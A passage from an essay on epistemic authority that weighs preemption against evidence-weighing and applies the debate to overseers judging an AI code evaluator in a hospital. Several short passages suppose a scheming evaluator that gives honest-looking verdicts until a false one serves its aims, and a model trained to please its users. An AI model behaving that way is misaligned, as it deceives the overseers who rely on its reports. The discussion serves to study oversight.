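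By the same comparison, strong disagreement alone doesn't justify the hospital engineer in withdrawing trust from the evaluator. An engineer who is 99% confident that the evaluator is the better judge, and 90% confident that the program is unsafe, already allows a 10% chance that the verdict "safe" is correct, which is ten times the chance of having misjudged the evaluator. But if the evaluator's report relied on a safeguard in a file that doesn't exist, the engineer could be almost as sure that the evaluator is wrong as the patient is about the pills.

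The conditional reading could become an excuse to demote any expert who says something unwelcome. It avoids this only if the two credences are reasonable, and the rule doesn't explain how to make them so. The conditional reading also gives the weighing side much of what it wanted, because the patient now uses all the available evidence to decide whom to trust.

### Which reasons an expert replaces

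Grundmann thinks even Zagzebski concedes too much. He argues that if the physician's judgment has taken away the force of the patient's medical reasons, no number of those reasons can overturn that judgment.

His own defence of preemption, developed with Jan Constantin, starts from two ways evidence can defeat a belief. Suppose some widgets look red to Fred. If a reliable witness says they are white, Fred has a reason to believe they are not red, which he can weigh against how they look. If a colleague instead says that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however many times he looks, because white widgets would also look red under that lamp. Philosophers call this second kind of evidence an undercutting defeater.

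In a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue that an expert's belief typically undercuts a layperson's reasons in this way. Learning what the expert believes gives the layperson reason to think that someone better at the task has already evaluated the same evidence. Using that evidence again would count it twice or replace the expert's assessment with a worse one.

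Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support different answers. Even then, the expert's judgment replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field. These limits make the view much more plausible and bring it close to Lange's list of defeaters, which also lets the layperson keep reasons that the expert has probably not considered.

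The patient can therefore reject the pills on non-medical grounds. Grundmann suggests that the patient would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so this physician must disagree with other physicians. He admits that a patient in an isolated community would lack this evidence and that it could then be rational to accept the prescription. At most, the high stakes might require asking more doctors first. This is hard to accept, but the example may be less troublesome than he allows, because anyone who has to sleep knows, without any medical knowledge, that they cannot swallow more than one pill a second for the rest of their life.

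Such outside reasons can be enough to reject an answer. In another of Grundmann's examples, five friends share a bill of €242, and one of them calculates in his head that each owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the division, because a share cannot be larger than the whole. Agreement among other people can also be enough. Grundmann imagines an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople all reach the same answer independently, they outweigh the expert. If each is right 51% of the time on a yes-or-no question, about 55 of them would be enough to match the expert. An engineer who doubts a verdict could use this by asking colleagues to review the change before telling them what to look for.

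### Experts who lie

Everything so far assumes that the expert is honest. Keren thinks an epistemic authority can give people a duty to believe, making it irresponsible for them to form their own view from the evidence. In *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), Jarczewski asks whether such duties can exist if the preemption thesis is false, and treats abusive authority as a practical risk of accepting them. Lackey had earlier focused on that risk in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021).

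One of Lackey's cases, as Hexsel describes it, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose such a doctor assures a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. That is a claim about gynaecology, so if his judgment replaces her own reasons on questions in his field, she seems to have to believe him and conclude that he is not assaulting her. Lackey takes this as a reason to reject preemption, including the newer versions that Constantin and Grundmann defend.

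Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and this doctor does not believe what he is telling the patient. That is true but of little use to her, since she cannot tell what he believes. Hexsel's other reply is more helpful. The patient can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether he was treating her properly or assaulting her, so she cannot learn from his assurance which he is doing. This reasoning requires only a general understanding of how people behave, not medical knowledge, so the doctor's expertise gives her no reason to set it aside.

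This is a good defence of a narrow version of preemption, but the patient still has to judge whether the doctor is honest. If an honest doctor and a predatory one are equally likely to give her the same assurance, she needs other evidence, such as the doctor's conduct or another doctor's opinion. Arguments for preemption support trusting an expert's competence but not his intentions. An overseer is in a similar position with an AI evaluator that might be scheming.

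### Losing one's own reasons

Even if deference improved accuracy, it might reduce understanding. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach" to authority and argues that it causes problems, especially when the authority and the other person already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it too. Under preemption, she would replace her proof with the professor's opinion as her reason for believing the theorem. She would still believe it, but no longer because she understood it. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how their own reasons fit into the larger picture.

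Grundmann accepts part of this. He still thinks it is safer for a layperson to rely on the expert even when they agree, because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. But he separates forming a belief from coming to understand it. The layperson first adopts the expert's belief and then practises weighing the evidence, without yet relying on the conclusions they reach. Once those conclusions regularly match the expert's, the layperson has become an expert too and can rely on their own conclusions. The engineer could practise by writing a verdict on each change before looking at the evaluator's verdict.

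A middle position would be to replace one's own reasons in some kinds of cases and add to them in others, depending, for instance, on whether one agrees with the authority. Lackey rejected this in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), arguing that neither policy is right as a general rule, even for only cases of agreement or only cases of disagreement.

Critics have also objected that preemption cuts beliefs off from the reasons that ought to support them. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, calls this "unhinging proper bases", a phrase taken from Jäger, and doubts that people can hold a reason without letting it affect what they believe. A belief that ignores some of the believer's good reasons can only be so well justified. Someone who carefully combines those reasons with the authority's view may also be right just as often as someone who replaces them. Zagzebski answers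 that people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their evidence, and that they should choose the true beliefs. She agrees that the psychology needs more study.

The loss becomes serious if the authority later fails. Lackey points out that people who have relied entirely on an authority stop collecting evidence, listening to critics and making connections for themselves. If they then have reason to reject the authority, they have little else to rely on.

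People who must answer for a judgment are also worse off without reasons of their own. In another of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda is away when a patient's scans arrive. Just before the appointment, a competent colleague tells her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer but has no time to give details. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but argues that she still shouldn't simply announce it to the patient as an expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. An engineer who signs off a change knowing only that the evaluator rated it safe has the same problem when a colleague asks why.

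Lackey concludes that we should always treat experts as advisers and their testimony as evidence, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. She thinks this also makes it easier to identify good experts when experts disagree, because people can judge who explains the issues clearly and listens well. This is the weakest part of her proposal, because an adviser can be clear and persuasive but still wrong.

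How much one loses by setting one's own reasons aside depends on the question. Popowicz contrasts someone who asks the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with a patient who asks a doctor about treatment. Everyday experience of large objects provides almost no evidence about quarks, so the person asking Higgs loses very little by ignoring it. The patient knows what the symptoms feel like, which the doctor needs to know to make a diagnosis. The patient also knows whether they would give up some years of life for better health in the rest, which helps determine the right treatment.

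### Moral questions

Zagzebski applies her theses to moral beliefs as well. If someone else is more likely than I am to be right about a moral question, I can be justified in taking their answer on authority, as I could with a medical question. She makes an exception for moral understanding, which she thinks other people can help me gain but cannot give me through testimony.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that moral belief should rest on understanding. The appeal of this view is clearest for people who have to make many moral decisions. Suppose a ward manager gives the last bed to one of two patients because a model correctly judged that this patient had the better claim. The manager has a true belief but cannot explain the decision to the other patient, and will not know whether the same answer holds next week, when the facts are slightly different. The manager also did the right thing,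 but not for the reasons that made it right.

These are good reasons to want moral understanding, but they do not show that someone who lacks it should stick with their own judgment. The patient with the better claim still needs the bed while the manager is learning. The manager seems able to follow Grundmann's order here too, believing first and understanding later.

Paulina Sliwa defends relying on moral testimony, and Lackey quotes one of her reasons. A person who worries that their moral judgment is biased cannot fix the problem by thinking harder, because the further thinking may be biased too and may explain good advice away. Sliwa describes moral advice as "a means to put an end to one's reflections". Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that they are bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is very good at it. If they weigh the colleague's view of a remark against their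 own impressions, sexist attitudes may affect the weighing, so they would do better to take the colleague's word for it, at least on this kind of question.

This is a strong case for deferring, but it depends on knowing that the colleague is reliable. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey also discusses, argues that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is right, and that moral expertise has no such check. Anyone can test the evaluator's judgment about a backup by restoring it. The nearest equivalent for a moral adviser is a history of advice that one first resisted and later accepted. That is a record of beliefs surviving reflection, as in Zagzebski's second thesis, so Lackey's objection about insular communities applies to it.

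Her example of a pastor shows the danger. A churchgoer who regards the pastor as an authority on morality hears him declare that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her own reasons, she should believe him despite the overwhelming evidence against his claim. Grundmann replies that she can reject the claim because she knows that other moral authorities disagree with the pastor. He accepts that in an isolated community, where she could not know this, it would be rational for her to believe the pastor, and says that rational beliefs are sometimes false. In the pill example, a patient in that position could still rely on plain facts about swallowing and sleep. But the churchgoer's best evidence is what she knows about women and men, which preemption requires her to set aside.

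Deference is easier to defend on questions related to a moral dispute than on the dispute itself. Alvin Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments bear on them. People who disagree completely about a primary question often agree about the secondary ones. The ward manager could rely on a model to explain the arguments for treating the sickest patients first and to predict who would survive, since the hospital can check both. Those checks would not show how often the model is right about who should get the bed.

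## Arguments about whether an opaque AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski, Lackey and the other philosophers who argue about preemption wrote mainly about human experts, who have beliefs, understand their subject and can partly explain how they reached a conclusion. An AI evaluator may have no beliefs or understanding. It is also usually opaque, meaning nobody, including its developer, can trace in useful detail how it got from the code to the verdict. Someone could therefore accept every argument for deferring to authorities and still deny that the evaluator is one.

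### What an authority needs

On the conventional definition, an epistemic authority is someone whose superior knowledge or ability in some field enables them to inform us through testimony. Most philosophers think testifying requires an intention to communicate. If AI systems have no intentions, they cannot testify, so they cannot be authorities however accurate they are.

Rico Hauswald rejects this conclusion in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) because people's relations with language models closely resemble a layperson's relations with experts. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald sees three ways to deal with the resemblance: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He takes the third, and says that people defer to a system when they treat its outputs as strong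 enough signs of the truth to be believed. This requires only a reliable connection between the outputs and the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, since they reliably indicate it. One way to exclude the rings is to ask who evaluates the evidence. Someone who counts rings evaluates the evidence themselves, whereas the evaluator assesses the code that the engineer would otherwise have to assess. This matters for preemption because Constantin and Grundmann's reason for replacing one's own judgment is that someone better at the task has already evaluated the evidence. The evaluator has done so in the sense their argument requires, even if it has no beliefs.

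Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. They think a person and an AI system together can be both an expert and an authority if the person makes the system's abilities their own.

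This could help the hospital's board decide whether to trust an engineer who uses the evaluator. It doesn't help the engineer when the two disagree, because the pair then has no single verdict. Understanding is still a good sign in an adviser, because someone who understands why to check a new backup before deleting the old one can probably cope with an unfamiliar storage system. A system that has only learned patterns may fail there without warning. But the hospital can test the evaluator on unfamiliar storage systems without first deciding whether it understands anything.

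Boisseau (2026) criticizes the popular comparison between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that AI can be a scientific instrument and an expert at once. The evaluator fits this description fairly well, since the hospital can calibrate it on old changes, as it would a thermometer, and the engineer can also ask it about the order of deletion.

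Mizrahi offers two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that if they are "bullshit machines", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of producing talk that shows no concern for the truth, their outputs deserve no epistemic respect. This is a good reason not to trust an answer just because it is fluent. But people trust thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either, and the evaluator's record is evidence of how often its verdicts are true. The second argument is that models cannot take responsibility for their outputs. That is hard to dispute, but it matters more for acting on a verdict than for believing it. If a model makes fewer mistakes than a physician who could lose their licence, the patient should still think the model's diagnosis more likely to be right.

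### Lange's case against AI preemptionism

Lange agrees with those who think an authority needs only to be in a reliably better position to judge. AI already seems to play the role of an authority, which Lange takes as a reason to reject definitions that require an authority to have beliefs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* then discusses how people should respond to systems that qualify as authorities.

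One answer is AI preemptionism, which extends preemption to the outputs of a recognised AI authority. The track-record argument supports it, and Lange thinks AI makes it especially attractive because some systems don't get tired, lack certain human biases, and improve faster than a person could. Lange also says they work without social or economic pressure. That last claim is doubtful, since a company may train its evaluator to please customers.

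Lange rejects AI preemptionism because three familiar objections to preemption seem stronger when the authority is an AI system. The first is that authorities overlook things. Users impressed by a system's success may assume it has already considered whatever they know, and so defer to it more completely than to a person whose fallibility is easier to see. This is mainly an objection to how people would apply preemption, since Grundmann's version already exempts reasons the expert probably lacks, but it is still serious if users cannot tell which reasons those are.

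Lackey's worry about insular communities also applies to AI systems, which can shape what people read as well as what they conclude. Lange argues that these systems lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that others can inspect. That is true of an image classifier that returns only a label. Language models do write out reasons and express doubt, but it is unclear whether those signs are informative.

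The remaining objection, from Jäger, is that preemption separates beliefs from their proper grounds. People share enough background with a human expert to reconstruct some of the expert's reasoning. A doctor who defers to a system that returns only a diagnosis gives up their own medical reasons without getting new ones. The doctor does get evidence that the system is usually right, which may be enough to justify believing the diagnosis, but that evidence won't help them notice if a later symptom doesn't fit.

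### Four grounds for holding back

Lange's alternative is a form of total-evidence weighing in which the user defers unless one of four grounds applies.

Domain mismatch would apply if the hospital bought a kind of storage that nobody had validated the evaluator on. This ground is easy to use with a system that reads one type of scan but harder to use with a general language model, because a change to a backup program and a change to a web page may be in the same programming language and look like the same task.

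Evidence of unreliability means signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, so someone has to sort the errors by type. Suppose 20 of the 100 changes involved deleting files, and all five of the evaluator's errors were among them. Then the evaluator was right about 75% of those changes, which is worse than the engineer's overall record of 85%.

A conflicting authority is a person or AI system that is about as reliable as the model but disagrees with it. If two evaluators are each right 95% of the time and disagree about whether a change is safe, exactly one of them is right, and their overall records give no reason to prefer either. As models improve, fewer people will be as reliable as they are, so the conflicting authority will increasingly have to be another model.

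New evidence covers independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange suggests either weighing them against the output or giving them to the system and asking for a new assessment. The engineer could ask the evaluator about the order of deletion. A changed verdict would be weak evidence of a fault, because language models tend to agree with their users. To test for this tendency in the evaluator, the engineer could object to other changes on grounds they know to be baseless. If the evaluator accepts those objections too, its agreement about the order of deletion is very weak evidence.

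None of these grounds directly covers dishonesty. A scheming evaluator could stay within its validated domain, show no recurring errors and agree with other evaluators until a false verdict would serve its aims.

### How far the account differs from preemption

Suppose the engineer thinks a change is unsafe, the evaluator rates it safe, and none of the four grounds applies. Under Lange's rule, the engineer should defer, as under preemption. Grundmann's limits on preemption also exempt mostly the same cases as Lange's grounds. On yes-or-no questions, it is hard to find a case where Lange and a careful preemptionist would reach different answers.

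Combining the two judgments and adopting the evaluator's may lead to different levels of confidence. Suppose the engineer's and the evaluator's errors are independent. In 10,000 changes, the evaluator alone would be right about 1,425 and the engineer alone about 425, so the evaluator would be right in 77% of their disagreements. If the evaluator judged a change safe and the engineer disagreed, an engineer who combined the two judgments would be about 77% confident that it was safe, while one who adopted the evaluator's would be 95% confident. Both would believe the change was safe, but the difference between a 23% and a 5% chance of a fault matters a great deal for patient records.

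Under Lange's definition, the user combines the output with their own reasons, which supports the lower confidence. But the instruction to defer unless there is a ground for not deferring suggests the higher one. Lange gives no formula for combining the reasons, so the account doesn't determine which figure the engineer should use.

Opacity also makes the ground about new evidence hard to apply. If nobody can see what a system considered, it is nearly always plausible that it missed something, so a cautious user could withhold deference from almost any verdict they disliked. A strict user who demanded positive evidence of an oversight would rarely find any, and so would nearly always defer, as a preemptionist would. Lange's position can stay between these two extremes only if users can find out what the system took into account.

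The account is more demanding for users when they agree with the system, because they have to keep thinking about the question themselves to recognise a reason to hold back. Lange sees this as a way to preserve their skills and as an epistemic case for human oversight, separate from moral concerns such as accountability. That case depends on how often people catch real errors and how often they see errors that aren't there, which philosophy cannot settle.

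Lange also uses the account to argue that it is rational not to defer to a system with a poor record or undisclosed training data, even if refusing looks like mere hostility to new technology. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

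### Reliability without explanation

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that explanation is not indispensable to the use of an opaque system. He describes a demanding kind of explanation, which shows how a recommendation follows from causal relationships in the field and from principles for acting on them. Doctors often cannot explain their own decisions this way. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of opaque systems, presents these examples as the best objection to its own argument.

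*“Just” accuracy?* quotes London, who says that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. He therefore thinks hospitals should prioritize testing a model's accuracy over explaining how it works. According to *Diffused responsibility*, he also thinks trying to make a model interpretable can be deceptive or harmful.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, evidence that a system is reliable can justify believing its results even if nobody can follow its calculations. Such evidence includes tests against known results and a history of successful use. They add that a trustworthy result is not enough to justify a treatment, because the physician still has to consider what would be good for the patient.

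The comparison with drugs is weak because a model, unlike lithium, can work better in a trial because of the scanner the hospital used. Suppose a system learned to recognise pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's portable scanner leaves on images of its sickest patients. It would do well in every test on that hospital's images and much worse elsewhere. *Essentials for AI Research in Cardiology* describes a real model that accurately predicted patients' race from medical images alone, so a diagnostic system could be relying on race even if nobody had given it that information.

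The best argument for wanting some insight into a system is that without it, an overseer may not know where the system stops being reliable. Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. It could be right about 940 of the 970 with common conditions but only 10 of the 30 with a rare one. The 95% average would be badly misleading for a patient with the rare condition, because the model is right about only a third of those patients.

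A defender of reliability can answer that the hospital should keep a separate record for the rare condition. That would work only if someone thought to separate those patients. Similarly, nobody would compare scanners unless they suspected that the scanner mattered. Even a rough explanation can help people choose the right test, which can then show whether the explanation was correct.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes how developers can check software that estimates which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. They can mask those parts and see whether the model's performance drops, or compare the estimates of several such programs. No single method is foolproof, but Peters thinks several together can give good grounds for confidence. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also argues that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians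 and AI more accurate.

Peters is responding to the philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks opacity is a more serious problem. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientific collaboration depends on trust between agents who can answer for their actions, which AI systems cannot do. She adds that researchers cannot take informed responsibility for a process that nobody can inspect. Peters replies that this standard would rule out trusting scientists too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on the scan, her training and her past accuracy, but she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her diagnosis.

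Peters does not think reliability is enough, though. Developers must also have the relevant experts verify the model, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring and constraining it, and provide explanations that are faithful enough to how it works, given the stakes. These conditions are sensible, but the comparison with the neuroradiologist is a little too favorable to AI, because her colleagues have much longer experience with the mistakes radiologists make than with those of a new model.

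Patients can question a physician. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that this matters because medical statistics describe groups, and a physician has to work out what they mean for one patient. In 2021, many people considering a COVID-19 vaccine had already heard the published risks and wanted a doctor to explain what those meant for them. Funer accepts that accuracy is often sufficient, but thinks that many medical decisions, perhaps most, also require reasons that a patient can discuss. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, see the same tension between accuracy and explanation. They think practitioners would have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with more accurate systems, although those systems will often be opaque.

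Disputes over stopping treatment, for example, often arise because it is unclear whether the doctors' reason is that treatment is hopeless or that resources are scarce, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. The family could not learn the reason from an opaque model's prediction, however accurate.

Bell describes a compromise from Amber Ross (2024), who thinks deferring to an opaque model can be justified only if three minimal conditions hold: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, transparent models are not practically capable of it, and nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. A hospital with ten software changes a week would not meet these conditions, because its engineers could review them all, but one with thousands a day might. The conditions rule out choosing an opaque system merely for convenience,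 but they don't establish that the system is accurate, so the hospital would also need evidence of its accuracy.

### Choosing between experts when one is a model

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The engineer has this problem when the evaluator and a storage specialist disagree about a fault that the engineer doesn't understand. Some philosophers doubt that novices can solve it. Watson (2025), for example, argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

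Goldman identifies five sources of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Bell argues that agreement, bias and track record carry over to AI, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be right and don't depend on its having beliefs. They do carry over, but some of them are much weaker evidence about an AI than about a human expert.

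**Arguments** lose the most value as evidence of expertise when the expert is an AI model. Since novices often cannot follow the technical steps, Goldman suggests that they also look at how well each expert answers the other's objections. A person who argues fluently about storage systems has probably worked with them for years, but a language model can argue fluently for either verdict on request. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that such models differ sharply from people in how they relate to knowledge, and coins the word "Epistemia" for what happens when systems give convincing answers without the processes by which people normally form, test and revise beliefs. An engineer can still rely on steps that are easy to check, such as a claim that a particular file contains a safeguard.

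Agreement among experts is useful only to the extent that they reach their views independently. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would believe whatever the guru said. Similarly, a thousand copies of one AI evaluator add little to the judgment of a single copy. Models from different companies are better, but they may have learned from much of the same text. A weaker but independent reviewer can be more useful than another copy. For example, if an evaluator that is right 95% of the time and an independent human reviewer who is right 85% of the time both rate a change as safe, the chance that it is safe rises to about 99%.

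Appraisals of people include degrees, licences and references, while appraisals of models come from developers' tests and outside evaluators. A physician who passes a licensing exam usually has many abilities that the exam doesn't test, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Models' abilities are less even, so an appraisal is weaker evidence about tasks outside the test. An outside evaluator's report is better evidence than the developer's, because the developer has a product to sell.

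**Interests and biases** are harder to discover in a model than in a human expert. The engineer can ask who pays the storage specialist, but learning what the evaluator's training rewarded would require records that the developer may not publish. Bell compares a biased expert to a model whose training data wrongly omits something, but a model can also have learned to please its users.

Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an expert, **track records** remain the most useful when the expert is an opaque AI system. Goldman thought they might be the novice's best evidence about human experts too. A novice who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named.

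Models are easier to test like this than people. The hospital could give the evaluator 10,000 old changes to review, far more than anyone could ask of the storage specialist. With 95 correct verdicts out of 100, the evaluator's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. With 9,500 out of 10,000, the range would narrow to between 94.6% and 95.4%, at least for changes like those in the test. The hospital would also have enough cases to examine deletions separately. It would have to make sure that the evaluator had not seen the outcomes in training.

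## Mathematical models of how much weight to give

Even with a precise error rate, the engineer doesn't know how confident to be about a particular change when the evaluator's verdict conflicts with their own reading of the code. Philosophers have mostly discussed such conflicts in terms of believing or not believing something. If overseers use probabilities instead, they can calculate how much weight a verdict deserves and see what that weight depends on.

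### Averaging two opinions

Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a change is safe, while the engineer was only 20% confident before hearing this. The engineer also thinks there is a 95% chance that the evaluator is the better judge of the question. A rule known as weighted deference uses that 95% as the weight on the evaluator's opinion:

new credence = A(p) × (credence that the AI is superior) + S(p) × (credence that it is not)

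A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. A(p) is the AI's credence in a claim p, and S(p) is the overseer's. The engineer's new credence that the change is safe should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.865.

An engineer who was certain of the evaluator's superiority would adopt its 90%, as preemption requires. With any less certainty, the engineer's own opinion still counts, as it does in total-evidence weighing. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives two reasons why complete certainty is rarely justified. Nobody should believe even an excellent forecaster who predicts that it will rain eggplants, and people can't be sure that they can identify good advisers. Total-evidence weighing is therefore right in almost every real case, though its answer often differs very little from preemption's. Here the engineer's opinion moves the answer by only 3.5 percentage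 points.

The engineer needs evidence, independent of their disagreements, that the evaluator is the better judge. Elga imagines two equally good judges of horse races who compare their verdicts on a long series of races. A judge who was 70% confident of being right in each disagreement would end up extremely confident of having the better record, without learning who won any of the races. An overseer who counts every disagreement as the AI's error makes the same mistake.

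Weighted deference also has a limitation: an average always lies between the two opinions. That makes sense if the engineer's opinion is only a fallback in case the evaluator turns out not to be superior. But two witnesses who independently say the same thing should make us more confident than either would alone, and an average can't reflect that added confidence.

### An AI that is right nine times in ten

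To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all changes are safe and half are faulty, so the engineer starts with even odds. The evaluator judges 90% of each kind correctly and the engineer 75%. Their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Out of 1,000 changes, they would do as follows:

| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
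| **Engineer right** | 675 | 75 |
| **Engineer wrong** | 225 | 25 |

They disagree about 300 changes (30%), and the evaluator is right about 225 of those (75%). They agree about the other 700 and are right about 675 of them (96.4%).

Elga's account of disagreement explains why the engineer should use these figures. When an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking about the question, of being right in a disagreement like this one. For the engineer, that is 25%. The chance depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. In Elga's example, you know that a friend can't think straight in hot weather and expect the friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements on hot days. When you disagree on such a day, you should be 80% confident that you are right.

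Weighted deference gives inaccurate estimates here. When the evaluator passes a change that the engineer would stop, their credences that it is safe are 90% and 25%. Averaging these with a 95% weight on the evaluator gives 86.75%, but only 75% of such changes are safe. When both would pass the change, any weighted average of their credences lies between 75% and 90%, but 96.4% of such changes are safe.

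Based on these records alone, the engineer should never reverse the evaluator. Reversing it in all 300 disagreements would lower accuracy to the engineer's 75%. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. When two judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the more accurate one must be right more often when they disagree.

But the engineer can investigate. If they looked into every disagreement and always found the truth, accuracy would rise from 90% to 97.5%, and only the 25 shared errors would remain. If they resolved only 80% of the disagreements correctly, accuracy would rise to 91.5%. If they resolved fewer than 75% correctly, they would do better to defer.

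The engineer also has to record the results of these investigations, not just the disagreements. The engineer and the evaluator agree 70% of the time, so an engineer who scored the evaluator against their own verdicts would put its accuracy at 70%, and it would look less accurate than the engineer, who is right 75% of the time.

The whole gain disappears if the engineer is wrong whenever the evaluator is. They would then both be right about 750 changes and both wrong about 100, and the engineer alone would be wrong about the other 150. Investigating those 150 disagreements would show that the evaluator was right every time, so accuracy would stay at 90%. Agreement would slightly lower the chance that the evaluator was right, from 90% to 88.2%.

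Assuming independence is therefore very optimistic if the second judge resembles the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of highly accurate AI judges. If the hospital replaced the engineer with a model that was right 75% of the time and whose errors had that correlation with the evaluator's, investigating every disagreement perfectly would raise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 7.5.

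### Evidence that the AI lacks

Sometimes the overseer knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than accept her 5% or ignore her.

You treat a forecaster as an expert when you adopt P′(H), her probability for a claim H. If you have extra evidence X, you can instead adopt P′(H | X), her probability for H given X, which Elga calls treating her as a guru.

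Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a change is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The engineer has a warning from the storage supplier that the evaluator never saw, and such warnings are three times as common before faulty changes as before safe ones. Under the guru rule, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so the engineer should be 75% confident. The calculation leaves out the engineer's other doubts about the code, because the rule replaces all of the overseer's reasons except the new one.

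It is harder to apply than it looks, because the engineer has to know how a better judge would interpret the warning. The warning might be harmless given everything else the evaluator knows about the program. The engineer could instead follow Lange's suggestion and ask the evaluator for a new assessment.

If the evaluator had already read the warning, its 90% would already reflect it, and the engineer would count the same evidence twice by lowering the figure to 75%. Since 90% of such changes would be safe, the engineer's confidence would be 15 points too low. Double counting can also make people overconfident. If the shared evidence had favoured safety by the same factor of three, the engineer would have raised the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or 96.4%, when the right figure was still 90%.

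The Brier score measures this loss of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the change is safe and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. If 90% of the changes are safe, someone who says 90% scores 0.090, someone who says 96.4% scores 0.094, and someone who says 75% scores 0.1125. Another argument against double counting is that if the engineer's 96.4% were more accurate, the evaluator should adopt it too, even though it would have learned only that a weaker judge had read the same evidence.

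The engineer in the 90/75 example was not necessarily double counting, even though both judges read the same code, because a verdict also depends on the reader's mistakes. If the two make mistakes independently, their agreement is evidence that neither has made one. The hospital can test this by taking the changes that the evaluator passed with 90% confidence and sorting them by the engineer's verdict. If 90% were safe whether or not the engineer agreed, the engineer's verdict adds nothing. If about 96% were safe when the engineer agreed and 75% when the engineer objected, it adds a great deal.

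An overseer can also prefer a model's judgment to their own without copying its probabilities. *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of your own. A LessWrong post, *local trust*, applies this idea to a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she says there is a 75% chance of rain, you become 70% confident. If you had to choose before hearing the forecast, you would rather let her make a decision that depended on the weather than make it yourself. It would be better still to hear the forecast, adjust it and then decide. A hospital could likewise prefer the evaluator's verdicts to an unaided engineer's and still want someone to correct the evaluator's stated confidence.

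### Sending each case to the better judge

Reading every change twice is expensive, so a hospital might route cases by confidence, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. It might also ask both the AI and a person how confident they are and follow whichever is more confident. Calibrated confidence isn't enough to make either rule safe.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that combine the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes-or-no decision. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate judge, which is a low standard. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following the more confident judge all fail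 this standard in some situations.

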